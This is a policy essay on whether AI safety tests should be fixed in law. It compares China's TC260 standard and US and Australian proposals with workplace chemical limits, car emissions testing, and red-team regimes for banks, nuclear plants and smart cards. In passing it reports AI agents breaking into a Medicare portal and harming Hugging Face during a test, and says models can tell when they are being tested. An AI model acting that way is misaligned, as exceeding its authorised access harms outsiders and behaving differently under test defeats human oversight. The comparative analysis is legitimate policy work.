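The national standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in February 2024. That document already contained the same minimum sizes for the question banks and the keyword library, the same pass marks, and the same monthly and weekly updates. None of these numbers changed in fourteen months, although attacks on AI models changed a good deal.

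The legal force of the numbers changed between the two versions. In 2024 most of the sizes and update intervals were recommendations, worded with "should", and missing them did not affect the overall result of an assessment. A company could miss the monthly target and still report that it fully met the requirements, as long as it updated its questions "in a timely manner", which was compulsory. The 2025 text uses firmer verbs, at least in translation, but puts the sizes and intervals in an appendix marked "for reference". Only the 90% mark appears in the main text, as a requirement. The monthly update is therefore not a strict legal duty in either version. CSET's translators also doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

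The 2025 text also simplified the main test. The 2024 document required three separate checks of 1,000 questions, by people, by keywords and by a classification model (a program that sorts content into categories). The 2025 text merged the keyword and classifier checks into one "technical" check. Automated checking is cheap, so the saving was probably small, but a company can now use whichever automated method it prefers.

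The revision dropped some material, as NIST's revision of its taxonomy did. The 2024 document had a chapter of general provisions that told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive humans or replicate itself, and to pay attention to AI's use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such chapter, and its list of 31 risks does not mention these dangers by name. It adds requirements for models that run on a user's own device.

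Neither document schedules a review of its numbers. China's Standardization Law sets a general limit of five years between reviews of a standard, so the 2025 text could remain unchanged until 2030. By then, a company that followed every recommendation would have updated its questions about sixty times while the pass mark stayed the same.

### Federal testing in the United States and Australia's proposal

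The US federal government tests models only if their developers agree. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to submit new models for evaluation and to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable ones before other trusted partners receive them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a passage saying that this part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The tests assess hacking ability, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), and federal agencies develop the benchmarks in a classified process. Officials finished the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework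 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has to review the benchmarks. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have separate agreements to let NIST's AI centre test models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI wants Congress to make such tests compulsory for the most powerful models.

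Australia plans to make independent evaluation compulsory. On 10 November 2026 its government announced a law for all "frontier AI" companies operating in the country, after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June and the company did not tell the authorities until September. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including one to "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change". The government has not yet published a draft bill, a threshold or a start date. Officials told reporters that the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If so, public officials would probably choose the test methods and could change them without waiting for companies.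 Companies would have to respond to updates, but the announcement does not oblige anyone to produce them. The ministers' statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, refers to expertise and oversight "as global standards evolve", which suggests that Australia may leave much of the revising to standards bodies abroad.

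## What is gained and lost by writing the test into the law?

None of the AI laws described so far contains an actual test with questions and a pass mark. China comes closest, but it put its pass marks in a recommended standard and lets companies write the questions. Legislators could go further and put the whole test in a statute. There is a good case for doing so, which can be checked against two older sets of rules, the US limits on chemicals in workplace air and the European laboratory test for cars. Neither is a statute, but governments found both so hard to change that they stayed largely fixed for decades.

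### The case for a fixed test

Suppose a statute lists 5,000 prompts, explains how to score the answers, and bans the sale of any chatbot that gives more than 25 harmful ones.

When the statute specifies the test, a start-up with two employees can run the prompts and know within a day or so whether it may sell its product. A state-of-the-art clause does not give small developers that certainty.

The regulator's job is easier too, because it runs the same prompts and works out the score. A company that scores 26 can't bring in an expert to argue that 26 was reasonable at the time. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has to decide what state-of-the-art testing is before it can show that a company fell short of it.

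Because the prompts never change, a fall from 20 harmful answers to 5 must come from the models. Stable rules also let companies plan. Nobody wants to install a ventilation system, or design an engine, for a limit that may change in two years. (This argument is weaker for chatbots, since developers can change their test software in days.)

Finally, legislators can weaken a statutory test only by voting to do so, usually in public, while an agency or committee can weaken a test in a new edition that few people read closely. NIST and China's standards authorities both dropped warnings in new editions. The changes may have been sensible, but no legislature debated them. Many members of standards committees work for the companies that will have to meet the standard. The legal limits on delegation may require an agency's approval of a committee's text, but they don't require the agency to review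 it skeptically.

### When a fixed rule pays for itself

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, gave a well-known economic account of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow uses "standard" to mean an open-ended duty, such as "drive carefully" or "use the state of the art", rather than a technical standard. A court settles what the duty requires after people act. The content of a "rule", such as a speed limit, is settled beforehand.

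Rules take more work to write than open-ended duties because lawmakers have to do the research in advance. They save work later, because everyone who wants to comply, and every court, would otherwise have to work out what the duty requires. Kaplow concludes that a rule is worth the extra work if it will apply to many similar cases. People are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

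Whether a detailed test is worth writing into law also depends on how long it stays current. Suppose that a test for chatbots costs $3 million to write and saves developers and the regulator $50,000 in experts and lawyers on each release. It then pays for itself after 60 releases, which takes one year if 15 companies each release four models a year. If the test goes out of date after that year, it only breaks even, but if it lasts five years, it saves five times what it cost. A similar test for recruitment software, which thousands of firms sell, would probably pay for itself within weeks. These figures are invented, but on this reasoning a fixed test seems to suit ordinary high-risk systems much better than the few most advanced models, where attackers' methods also change fastest.

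The sum leaves out the harm that a bad test lets through. It also assumes that a company that follows the rule achieves the rule's purpose.

### Four hundred limits from 1968

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, limits the concentration of certain chemicals in the air workers breathe. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let the agency adopt existing standards without hearings for two years, and in 1971 it adopted about 425 limits. About 400 of them came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association. The ACGIH kept revising its list every year, but OSHA's copy did not change.

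Congress had wanted the limits to be "constantly improved". But after the two years ended, OSHA had to go through a full procedure for each change, with a public hearing if anyone asked for one. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA must also show a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. By 1988 the agency had issued rules for only 24 individual substances, and it estimated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades.

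OSHA tried to update hundreds of chemical exposure limits at once. According to its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the final rule of January 1989 lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones. The agency expected the rule to prevent an average of 683 deaths a year. Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was insufficient, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, sued because it thought some of the limits were too weak. Together they challenged 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all of them.

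The opinion, reproduced in Justia's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, allowed OSHA to deal with many substances in one rule but held that each limit needed its own supporting evidence, which many lacked. OSHA appeared to have based its limit for bismuth telluride on a single study, which found almost no effects in animals at several times that concentration. It cited no study for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. It set the limit for vinyl bromide at a level where, by its own estimate, 40 more workers in every 1,000 would die. To show that dry cleaners could afford a lower limit on their main solvent, it compared their costs with the sales and profits of the whole personal services sector, which includes funeral parlours and barbers.

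The judges accepted that a mass update might have been the only practical way to modernise the limits, but wrote that OSHA would then have to ask Congress to change the Act. Seminario, a safety official at the AFL-CIO, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the court should have left the unchallenged limits in place.

OSHA then returned to its 1971 limits. In 1995 it began a more careful attempt with 60 priority substances, which it narrowed to 20 and then to 7. It studied those seven for several years but issued no rule, partly because exposure to some of them had fallen and companies had voluntarily adopted controls. Claims Journal (2014) reported that 95% of the limits still dated from 1971. OSHA has since replaced only a few, including those for silica and beryllium.

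The limits still give employers clear notice of what the law requires, but OSHA describes many of them as outdated on its website. It recommends that employers consider stricter lists, which it cannot enforce outside their own jurisdictions. An employer can therefore obey the law while exposing workers to levels that OSHA thinks may be hazardous.

A defender of fixed rules could answer that an agency failed here and that Congress could have updated the limits itself, but Congress has not done so in more than fifty years. A review clause alone would not have helped much either. Congress required a review of the outdoor air pollution limits every five years and set no such requirement for the workplace limits, but OSHA already knew its limits were old and needed an easier way to change them.

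The procedure that blocked the stricter limits would also have protected workers from an agency that wanted to loosen them. It is hard to draft a procedure that has only one of these effects. But for a list of attacks on AI models, a statute could at least specify how much evidence the agency needs to add each entry, and require a court that strikes out one entry to leave the rest in force.

### Whose numbers did the law freeze?

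About 90% of the 1989 limits were identical to those on the ACGIH's latest list, and the AFL-CIO also argued that OSHA had simply copied them. The court took no position on that, but noted that an agency may rely on outside experts only if it makes its own findings on what the statute requires. The ACGIH had different aims, and had explained that it set some limits to protect health and others to spare workers irritation or nuisance.

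In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), Castleman and Ziem found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the ACGIH's limits for 104 substances. For 15 of those, the association's documentation cited nothing else. Some company employees, listed as consultants, had taken the lead on limits for their own employers' chemicals. In *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), Roach and Rappaport compared limits with the studies that the association cited for them. The limits followed the workplace exposure levels in those studies much more closely than the rates of illness, so the committee seems to have considered what industry could already achieve.

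In the committee's defence, the companies often had the only data, so excluding them would have left it with less information. Full members of the ACGIH worked for governments and universities. Legislatures listen to industry too. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want from the state, and his examples included many statutes. California legislators used an ordinary amendment to remove from SB 813 the duty to keep AI test standards up to date.

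By 1988 the ACGIH, for all its faults, had a list that was stricter than the law for 212 substances, because its committee had kept meeting and had lowered many limits as new studies came out. OSHA's limits still reflected whatever influence industry had had on the committee by 1968. Writing a committee's test into law preserves its members' influence on the test and stops later members, including better ones, from correcting it.

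A committee of AI developers could do the same kind of damage by choosing attacks that their own models already resist. A law could make that harder by requiring the committee to publish the attacks it rejected and explain why.

### A test that every car passed

Until 2017, European carmakers measured the fuel use and emissions of new models with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). In a laboratory, a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds for about twenty minutes. The urban part of the sequence dated from 1970. Every model was tested on the same sequence, so buyers could compare cars, governments could tax them by their emissions, and from 2009 the EU could set targets for each manufacturer.

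Official emissions figures diverged over time from the emissions of cars on the road. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records that German drivers had entered on a website. The gap in fuel use is about the same, because burning a litre of fuel always releases nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide.

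| Cars first registered in | Official test | Road emissions above the official value, from drivers' records | From fuel meters in the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | – |
| 2016 | NEDC | about 37% | – |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | about 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | about 12% | 19% |

The table leaves out plug-in hybrids. The two kinds of record seem to differ partly because company cars use more fuel than private ones and the website has few company cars. Estimates also vary with the method. ICCT (2024) put the gap for 2022 at 14.1%, while the European Commission's figure for 2021 petrol cars was 23.7%, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

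Between 2009 and 2020, cars' official emissions under the NEDC fell by 26%, while their real-world emissions fell by 12%. A fixed test is supposed to make comparisons between years reliable, but more than half of this improvement appeared only in laboratory results. The test was still useful to researchers because it hardly changed, so they could be fairly sure that the widening gap came from the cars or the way people drove them.

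Much of the tuning was legal. For example, the NEDC ignored the weight and drag of optional extras and allowed a car to start with a full battery, which spared the engine some work. Carmakers also used illegal software, known as defeat devices. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of putting software in its diesel cars that recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, most of them outside the United States. Defeat devices don't explain the carbon dioxide gap, since they hid a different pollutant, but carmakers could tune their cars and build defeat devices because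 they knew exactly what the test would be.

Europe replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which covers a longer distance at higher speeds and takes account of optional extras. The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024) describes it as partly a reaction to the Volkswagen scandal, though work on it had begun years before. New models also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments, but only for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Peter Mock of the ICCT called for similar on-road limits on carbon dioxide and warned that the new test also had loopholes.

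The ICCT's researchers had expected the new test to halve the gap, but in 2018 it cut the gap by almost three quarters. The gap then began to grow again, as Mock had warned, although by less than one percentage point a year, compared with about two under the NEDC. The drivers' records suggest that it stopped growing in 2024.

### Age and predictability

A test can fail because science or the world has changed since it was written, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. The American exposure limits are a nearly pure case, because a solvent doesn't adapt to its legal limit. It is as toxic now as it was in 1971, but knowledge of its toxicity has changed. A scheduled review with a workable procedure would deal with this problem.

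A test can also fail because the people who have to pass it know what is in it. Volkswagen's software would have worked even against a week-old test, as long as the engineers had seen the procedure. Reviewing such a test more often doesn't solve this, because each new version is also public.

The NEDC had both problems. Its gentle accelerations were never much like real driving, but the sequence was the same in 2016 as in 2001, so that can't explain why the gap grew from 4% to 37%. Roads did not change that much either. Most of the growth more likely came from carmakers learning the test, with help from features such as air conditioning, which used fuel on the road but not in the laboratory. Replacing the test wiped out a good deal of that learning at once, so review does give some relief from predictability, until the tested companies learn the new version. Cars take years to develop, and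 the relief has lasted several years, but an AI developer can train a model against a newly published set of attacks in weeks.

The start-up could pass on its second day by adding a filter that recognises the 5,000 prompts, which considerably weakens the case for using them. A fixed test is fair because companies know in advance what it contains, but that knowledge also makes it easy to defeat.

Legislators can separate the two to some extent by specifying what counts as failure but not how testers will try to cause it. In the European on-road check, carmakers know the limits for each pollutant and the general conditions of the drive, such as the mix of town and motorway, but the traffic, weather and exact route vary. The lists of dangerous outcomes that Eichen describes would allow similar tests for chatbots, but with less certainty for developers, who could pass with one team of attackers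 and fail with a better one.

Another way is to measure what happens in use. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record the fuel they burn and the distance they travel, and the Commission has to compare the results with the official values. These measurements don't go out of date as a laboratory cycle does, and a carmaker can improve its results only by making cars that use less fuel on the road or by tampering with the meter. EU law also required the Commission to work out, by 2026, how it could adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 to stop the gap between official and real-world values from growing. Reports of real attacks on AI systems could be used in a similar way, but they are a poorer measure than fuel meters, which record almost all the fuel a car burns, because successful attacks often go unnoticed.

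### Weakening a rule by leaving it alone

The fuel meters exposed a much larger error in the test for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery at the start of a journey and then on petrol or diesel. The official value depends on a "utility factor", the share of the distance that regulators assume drivers cover on electricity. If a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on its engine, a utility factor of 80% gives it an official value of 30 grams. If its drivers cover only 20% of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 grams.

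Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more on the road than in the test, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. For 2024, Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives an average of 145 grams on the road and 24 in the test. The group campaigns for cleaner transport, but it took the figures from EU data on 220,000 cars.

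The EU had planned for this error by scheduling corrections to the utility factor, with the next due on 29 November 2026. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* reports that on 28 November the Commission proposed delaying it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, and backdating the change by the few days needed. The Commission acknowledged a "significant difference" between test and road. Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the Commission argued manufacturers needed short-term flexibility to invest in better models, and promised regular updates from road data after 2030. Carmakers had lobbied to cancel the correction, and the German industry association welcomed the delay.

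This is close to what defenders of statutory tests warn about. *Good on Paper*, by the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl (2026), reports that the change is technical, that it came at a weekend, and that a committee of officials from the member states is due to vote on it on 8 December. Parliament and the member states can still object. Earlier the same month, members of the European Parliament backed softer emissions targets for 2035, according to Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026). Writing the targets into legislation did not prevent this, though voters can at least find out who supported the change.

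But the carmakers in the hybrid case wanted to keep the existing rule. Its effect had been weakening every year as the gap widened, and the scheduled correction was due to restore some of it. If a statute had fixed the old utility factor with no date for revision, they would not have needed to lobby for a delay.

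## How do other regulated sectors test against attacks that change?

Unlike cars in an emissions laboratory, banks, nuclear plants, smart cards and payment systems face attackers who change their methods as defences improve. Each of these sectors has a working system for testing defences and its own way of including current threats in the tests.

| System | Who undergoes testing | How the current threat enters the test | How often | Who revises the method |
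|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms | Large firms that authorities select | An outside firm researches likely attackers before each test | At least every three years, unless the authority changes this | The European Commission, on drafts from financial supervisors |
| US nuclear plants | Every operating plant and two fuel facilities | A regulation describes the attacker, and restricted documents give the details | At least every three years | The nuclear regulator |
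| Smart cards | Products whose makers want a certificate | An expert group keeps a list of attack methods | Before certification, then normally within five years | The expert group, national authorities and the Commission |
| Payment card data | Companies that handle card data, with lighter duties for some | Testers review the past year's threats | At least once a year and after significant changes | The card industry's standards council |

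### Banks and fresh intelligence

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers attack the firm's live systems using the methods of the groups most likely to target it. An ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical flaws in a single system, whereas these testers may also trick employees and move from one system to another. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which closely follows TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks already used.

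Authorities normally select large firms for the tests: banks that regulators class as systemically important, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, leading exchanges and the biggest insurers. They can excuse a firm whose importance or technology doesn't justify a test, and they can also select other kinds of firm.

After the authority notifies a firm, the firm appoints a small control team to manage the test. The firm doesn't tell the staff who defend its systems about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. An outside intelligence provider then spends about four weeks studying the firm and its likely attackers, and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three, and at most one of them may be based on a threat that no known attacker poses yet.

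The authority approves the intelligence report, and the red team attacks for at least 12 weeks. If the red team gets stuck, it can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can still test the inner defences. Afterwards the red team and the defenders replay the attack together, and the firm sends the authority a plan for fixing each weakness.

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent negotiate with suppliers, and a researcher publishes an attack on such agents on 1 March 2027. An intelligence provider that starts work in April could propose a scenario that uses the attack, even if no criminal has tried it, because the rules allow one speculative threat. Nobody would have to amend a law or a standard first. But a bank that finished its test in February might not be tested against the attack until 2030.

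Article 26 of the European Union's DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. Testing every year would be hard because a firm that uses all the time allowed takes about 60 weeks from first notification to summary report, not counting the time the authority needs for its approvals.

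The delegated regulation contains no review clause, but DORA itself does. *Chapter IX* requires the Commission to review the Act by 17 January 2028 and report to Parliament and the Council, with a legislative proposal "where appropriate". The required topics include which technology suppliers count as critical and whether firms' reporting of cyber threats should remain voluntary. The list is a minimum, so the Commission can also examine the test procedure closely.

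Central banks have updated their guidance as the law has changed. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) appeared on 11 February 2025, two days before the Commission adopted the regulation the framework was meant to match. The regulation took effect on 8 July, as the National Law Review reported. In November the ECB published a guide to testing the large banks it supervises, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

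The law therefore fixes things that change slowly, such as the length of the attack and the testers' qualifications, and leaves the choice of attacks to whoever prepares the next test. This division seems right. The main drawback is that testers may not disclose results without authorisation, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the tests make banks safer or whether some intelligence providers do poor work.

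### Nuclear plants and a threat defined by regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires American nuclear plants to be able to repel a hypothetical attack called the design basis threat. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, and their weapons, vehicles and tactics. The NRC stages mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, to check whether a plant's guards can stop them.

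The public regulation describes this attacker only in general terms. Under the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the attackers may come in several groups, be willing to die and have help from an insider. The exact weapons and other details are in restricted documents, which the agency can update without amending the regulation if the changes fit its wording. The NRC changed "up to and including" to "including" in the passage on weapons to give itself flexibility.

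NRC staff review intelligence on terrorists and normally report to the commissioners twice a year. Yet by March 2006 the agency had revised the threat that plants must defend against only twice since the late 1970s, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The first revision added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear site, both in 1993. The second followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

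That revision came on 29 April 2003, when the NRC ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Plants had until 29 October 2004, just over three years after the attacks, to put new defences in place, although the NRC had ordered other security measures in the meantime. They had to hire guards and build barriers, so much of the delay would have remained even if the review had been much faster.

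In August 2005, Congress gave the NRC 90 days to start revising the regulation and 18 months to finish (U.S. Code, *Design basis threat rulemaking*). It also listed 12 factors for the agency to consider. The final rule came out in March 2007 and addressed several of them, including suicide attacks, attacks by water and cyber attacks. Aircraft were also on the list, but the NRC has never required plants to defend themselves against them. Congress had told the agency only to "consider" the factors, so it could reject one after considering it.

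The auditors worried more about how the NRC had chosen the weapons in 2003. Its threat staff showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some weapons would be too expensive to defend against. The staff then dropped certain weapons. NRC officials said they had analysed the intelligence further, but GAO replied that the intelligence had not changed. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. They considered it unreasonable to expect private guards to face these weapons, but had no written criteria for what was reasonable.

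GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners write down their criteria. The second recommendation would be useful for AI too. A private company can't defend itself against everything, so somebody has to decide which attacks it must withstand, and cost is a legitimate factor. But if the regulator publishes only the list of attacks that developers must withstand, readers can't tell whether it left out an attack because attackers can't carry it out or because developers found it too expensive to stop. A separate list of the attacks that attackers can carry out would show which reason applied.

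### How realistic are the mock attacks?

Before a mock attack, inspectors study the nuclear plant and rehearse on a model of it. They write scenarios aimed at its weak points, with help from members of the US military's Special Operations Command. The mock attackers, who use laser gear instead of live weapons, try to reach enough safety equipment that real attackers could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

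The NRC inspected each plant about once every eight years before September 2001. It moved to a three-year cycle afterwards, and in 2005 Congress wrote that interval into law.

By 1998, mock attackers had beaten the guards at 27 of the 57 nuclear plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises and rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Since 2018 it has rated between zero and two exercises a year as ineffective.

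Plants have almost certainly improved, but the two sets of figures measure different things, because the design basis threat, the guards and the scoring all changed in between. The way the exercises are run may also make the guards look better than they are. GAO's staff watched three inspections and found that plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, that the attacks came at similar times and that one employee's gestures may have given away the targets. Some of the referees were volunteers with no security background. An exercise also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant with good outer defences might never have to show that its inner ones worked. The "leg-up" in the European bank tests addresses this last problem.

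The mock attacks were still useful. At one plant the attackers reached their targets in two of three scenarios, though uncertainty about who had shot whom made the outcomes unclear. The owner spent $37 million on security over the next six months, and NRC officials concluded from a repeat inspection that the plant could defend itself.

GAO also noted a limit that more realistic mock attacks would not remove. Owners essentially design their security around the design basis threat, so a plant is ready for a real attack only to the extent that the attack resembles that threat. In 2006 the NRC had just approved a voluntary option that let plants that clearly beat the first two mock attacks face another one stronger than the design basis threat. An AI developer whose model passed every required test could learn something from a similar optional test.

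### Changing the test and keeping the interval

The NRC is now loosening the exercises, partly in response to President Trump's 2025 order to reform the agency. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff proposed letting plants help write the scenarios. They also planned to cap how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can use, with a scoring method the industry would develop. They would stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings. The staff acknowledged that people might see the oversight as less independent and think the exercises no longer covered the whole threat.

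In April the commissioners went further and decided that, once the current cycle of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC will move to observing a single exercise that the plant conducts itself (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that letting plants help to plan the exercises would add realism, because they know their own buildings best (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The agency would still pick the targets. The argument has some merit, since the attacker the NRC specifies has an insider's help, but a plant also has reason to prefer a scenario it can defeat. Lyman recalls that the industry made a similar proposal before 2001, and that the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises dismissed it as rubber-stamping.

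The agency will also stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Groom thinks this will make both sides concentrate on learning. It will also end the published results that outsiders can follow from year to year. The commissioners told staff to tighten oversight promptly if plants' performance declines, but a decline will be harder to see without the ratings.

None of these changes affected the three-year interval, because the statute sets it. Congress specified the frequency of the exercises more precisely than their content, so the agency could change the content. But the statute also says that the NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations and mitigate conflicts of interest. Lyman calls the new arrangement legally dubious, and a court might well ask whether watching an exercise counts as conducting one.

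*Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule the NRC proposed in June, would replace many detailed security requirements with performance goals and save an estimated $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. According to Lyman, it would also change the definition of sabotage, so that a deliberate meltdown would not count if the expected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. Such a change can make a test easier even if the attacker it assumes stays the same.

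### Smart cards and the price of an attack

Smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic identity cards, contain a small computer chip. An attacker may own the card, cut it open and study it for months. Manufacturers can have a chip evaluated under Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of technology. An independent laboratory attacks the chip, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. Since February 2025 the EU has run its own scheme, EUCC, based on Common Criteria. The scheme is voluntary, but buyers such as governments and banks often insist on a certificate.

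Laboratories work from a list of attack methods maintained by an expert group of certification bodies, laboratories, chip makers and card issuers. One method is to measure a chip's power consumption and work out its secret key from the pattern. Another is to hit the chip with a laser so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit. The group publishes short descriptions of the methods and shares the detailed catalogue only with organisations that need it. The EUCC regulation makes the group's scoring guide binding by listing it in an annex.

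Under that guide, each successful attack gets points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and number of cards it requires. The laboratory scores both developing the attack and repeating it on another card. At the highest level of assurance, a chip fails if any attack succeeds with fewer than 31 points.

An attack that needs a laser bench only a few laboratories own might score 33. Five years later, when second-hand benches are cheap, the same attack might score 29, and a chip that resisted well enough at first would now fail without having changed. Vassilev's advice for AI models also depends on what an exploit costs the attacker.

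A certificate normally lasts at most five years. During that time, the holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and can ask for a reassessment of an unchanged product if the threats have changed. National certification authorities endorse new editions of the guidance, and the Commission can amend the annex to adopt them. The EU's Cybersecurity Act also requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to evaluate each scheme at least every five years.

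Even so, an up-to-date list of attacks does not guarantee a good test. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab showed it could extract secret keys from widely used security chips made by Infineon. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The attack worked by measuring the chips' electromagnetic emissions, a method laboratories had known about for decades. Their list included this type of attack, but they missed this instance of it, much as the fixed tests of prompt injection did with MetaSecAlign.

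### Payment cards and numbered versions

PCI DSS is a set of security rules for companies that store, process or transmit payment card data. A council founded by the big card companies writes it, and merchants accept it in their contracts with banks. Companies covered by its penetration-testing rules must test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to their systems. Testers must follow an industry-accepted approach and consider the threats and vulnerabilities of the past 12 months, but the rules don't list the attacks to test. A small shop that leaves all card handling to a payment provider may not have to run these tests.

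The council revises the rules in numbered versions with staggered dates. It published version 4.0 in March 2022, and companies could keep using the previous version until 31 March 2024. Of the 64 new requirements, 51 were only recommendations until 31 March 2025. Companies therefore had three years to prepare for those 51, and the fixed dates made clear which version applied when.

The three-year delay also gave attackers time. Under one of the delayed requirements, online shops must detect unauthorised changes to their payment pages, where criminals plant code that copies card details. Criminals used this method in 2018 to steal data from hundreds of thousands of British Airways customers, six and a half years before the requirement became compulsory.

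The council can also act outside its normal cycle. In October 2014, researchers published an attack on SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic. Six months later, in April 2015, the council issued a new version that stopped accepting SSL as strong encryption. It gave companies until June 2016 to replace SSL in existing systems, then extended the deadline to June 2018, about three years after the new version, because many were not ready.

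Nevada law contains an undated reference to PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, so businesses that accept payment cards must comply with the current version by the date the PCI Security Standards Council sets. The card industry can therefore change what Nevada law requires without the legislature's approval. A federal agency could not allow this in its regulations.

### What would work for AI models

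These systems test rarely because each test takes so much work. A European bank test needs at least three experienced red-teamers for 12 weeks, on top of the intelligence work. Before the 2026 changes, NRC staff counted about 393 inspector-hours for one force-on-force inspection, not counting the guards' time. Attacking a chatbot takes much less work, because testers can run thousands of copies at once. Automated tests could therefore run on every release, though hiring experts to invent new attacks would still be expensive.

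DORA suggests one way to share that expense. Financial firms in the same group that use the same technology can undergo one joint test if it is cheaper and just as effective. The many companies that build chatbots on the same underlying model could likewise test that model jointly. Each would still have to test its own tools and data connections, where attackers often get in.

All four sectors keep something secret. Hiding the details of a laser attack makes sense when few people have the equipment to discover it. Anyone with an internet connection can look for ways to trick a chatbot, so keeping a whole class of attack secret would probably protect little and would stop smaller developers from preparing for it. Hiding the test prompts is more useful, so the NRC's split between a public description and restricted details could work for AI if the prompts were restricted the way weapon details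 are.

In the bank tests, the defenders don't know about the exercise. This would be harder to copy with AI, because a model is itself one of the defenders and some models can often tell when they are being tested. Testers could attack the ordinary product through the same interface customers use, without telling the staff who monitor it. This would be closer to a threat-led test than most laboratory evaluations are. It also carries risks that the European rules address, including crashes and lost data, and testers need a way to stop at once. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that even a supposedly isolated test can harm outsiders.

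The smart-card group can keep its list of attacks up to date partly because the community is small. Most new attacks come from specialised laboratories, many of which belong to the group or deal with its members. Attacks on AI models come from hundreds of papers a month, and from many people who don't write papers. A committee could still decide which attacks matter, but it would need a way for the public to submit them and someone to read the submissions.

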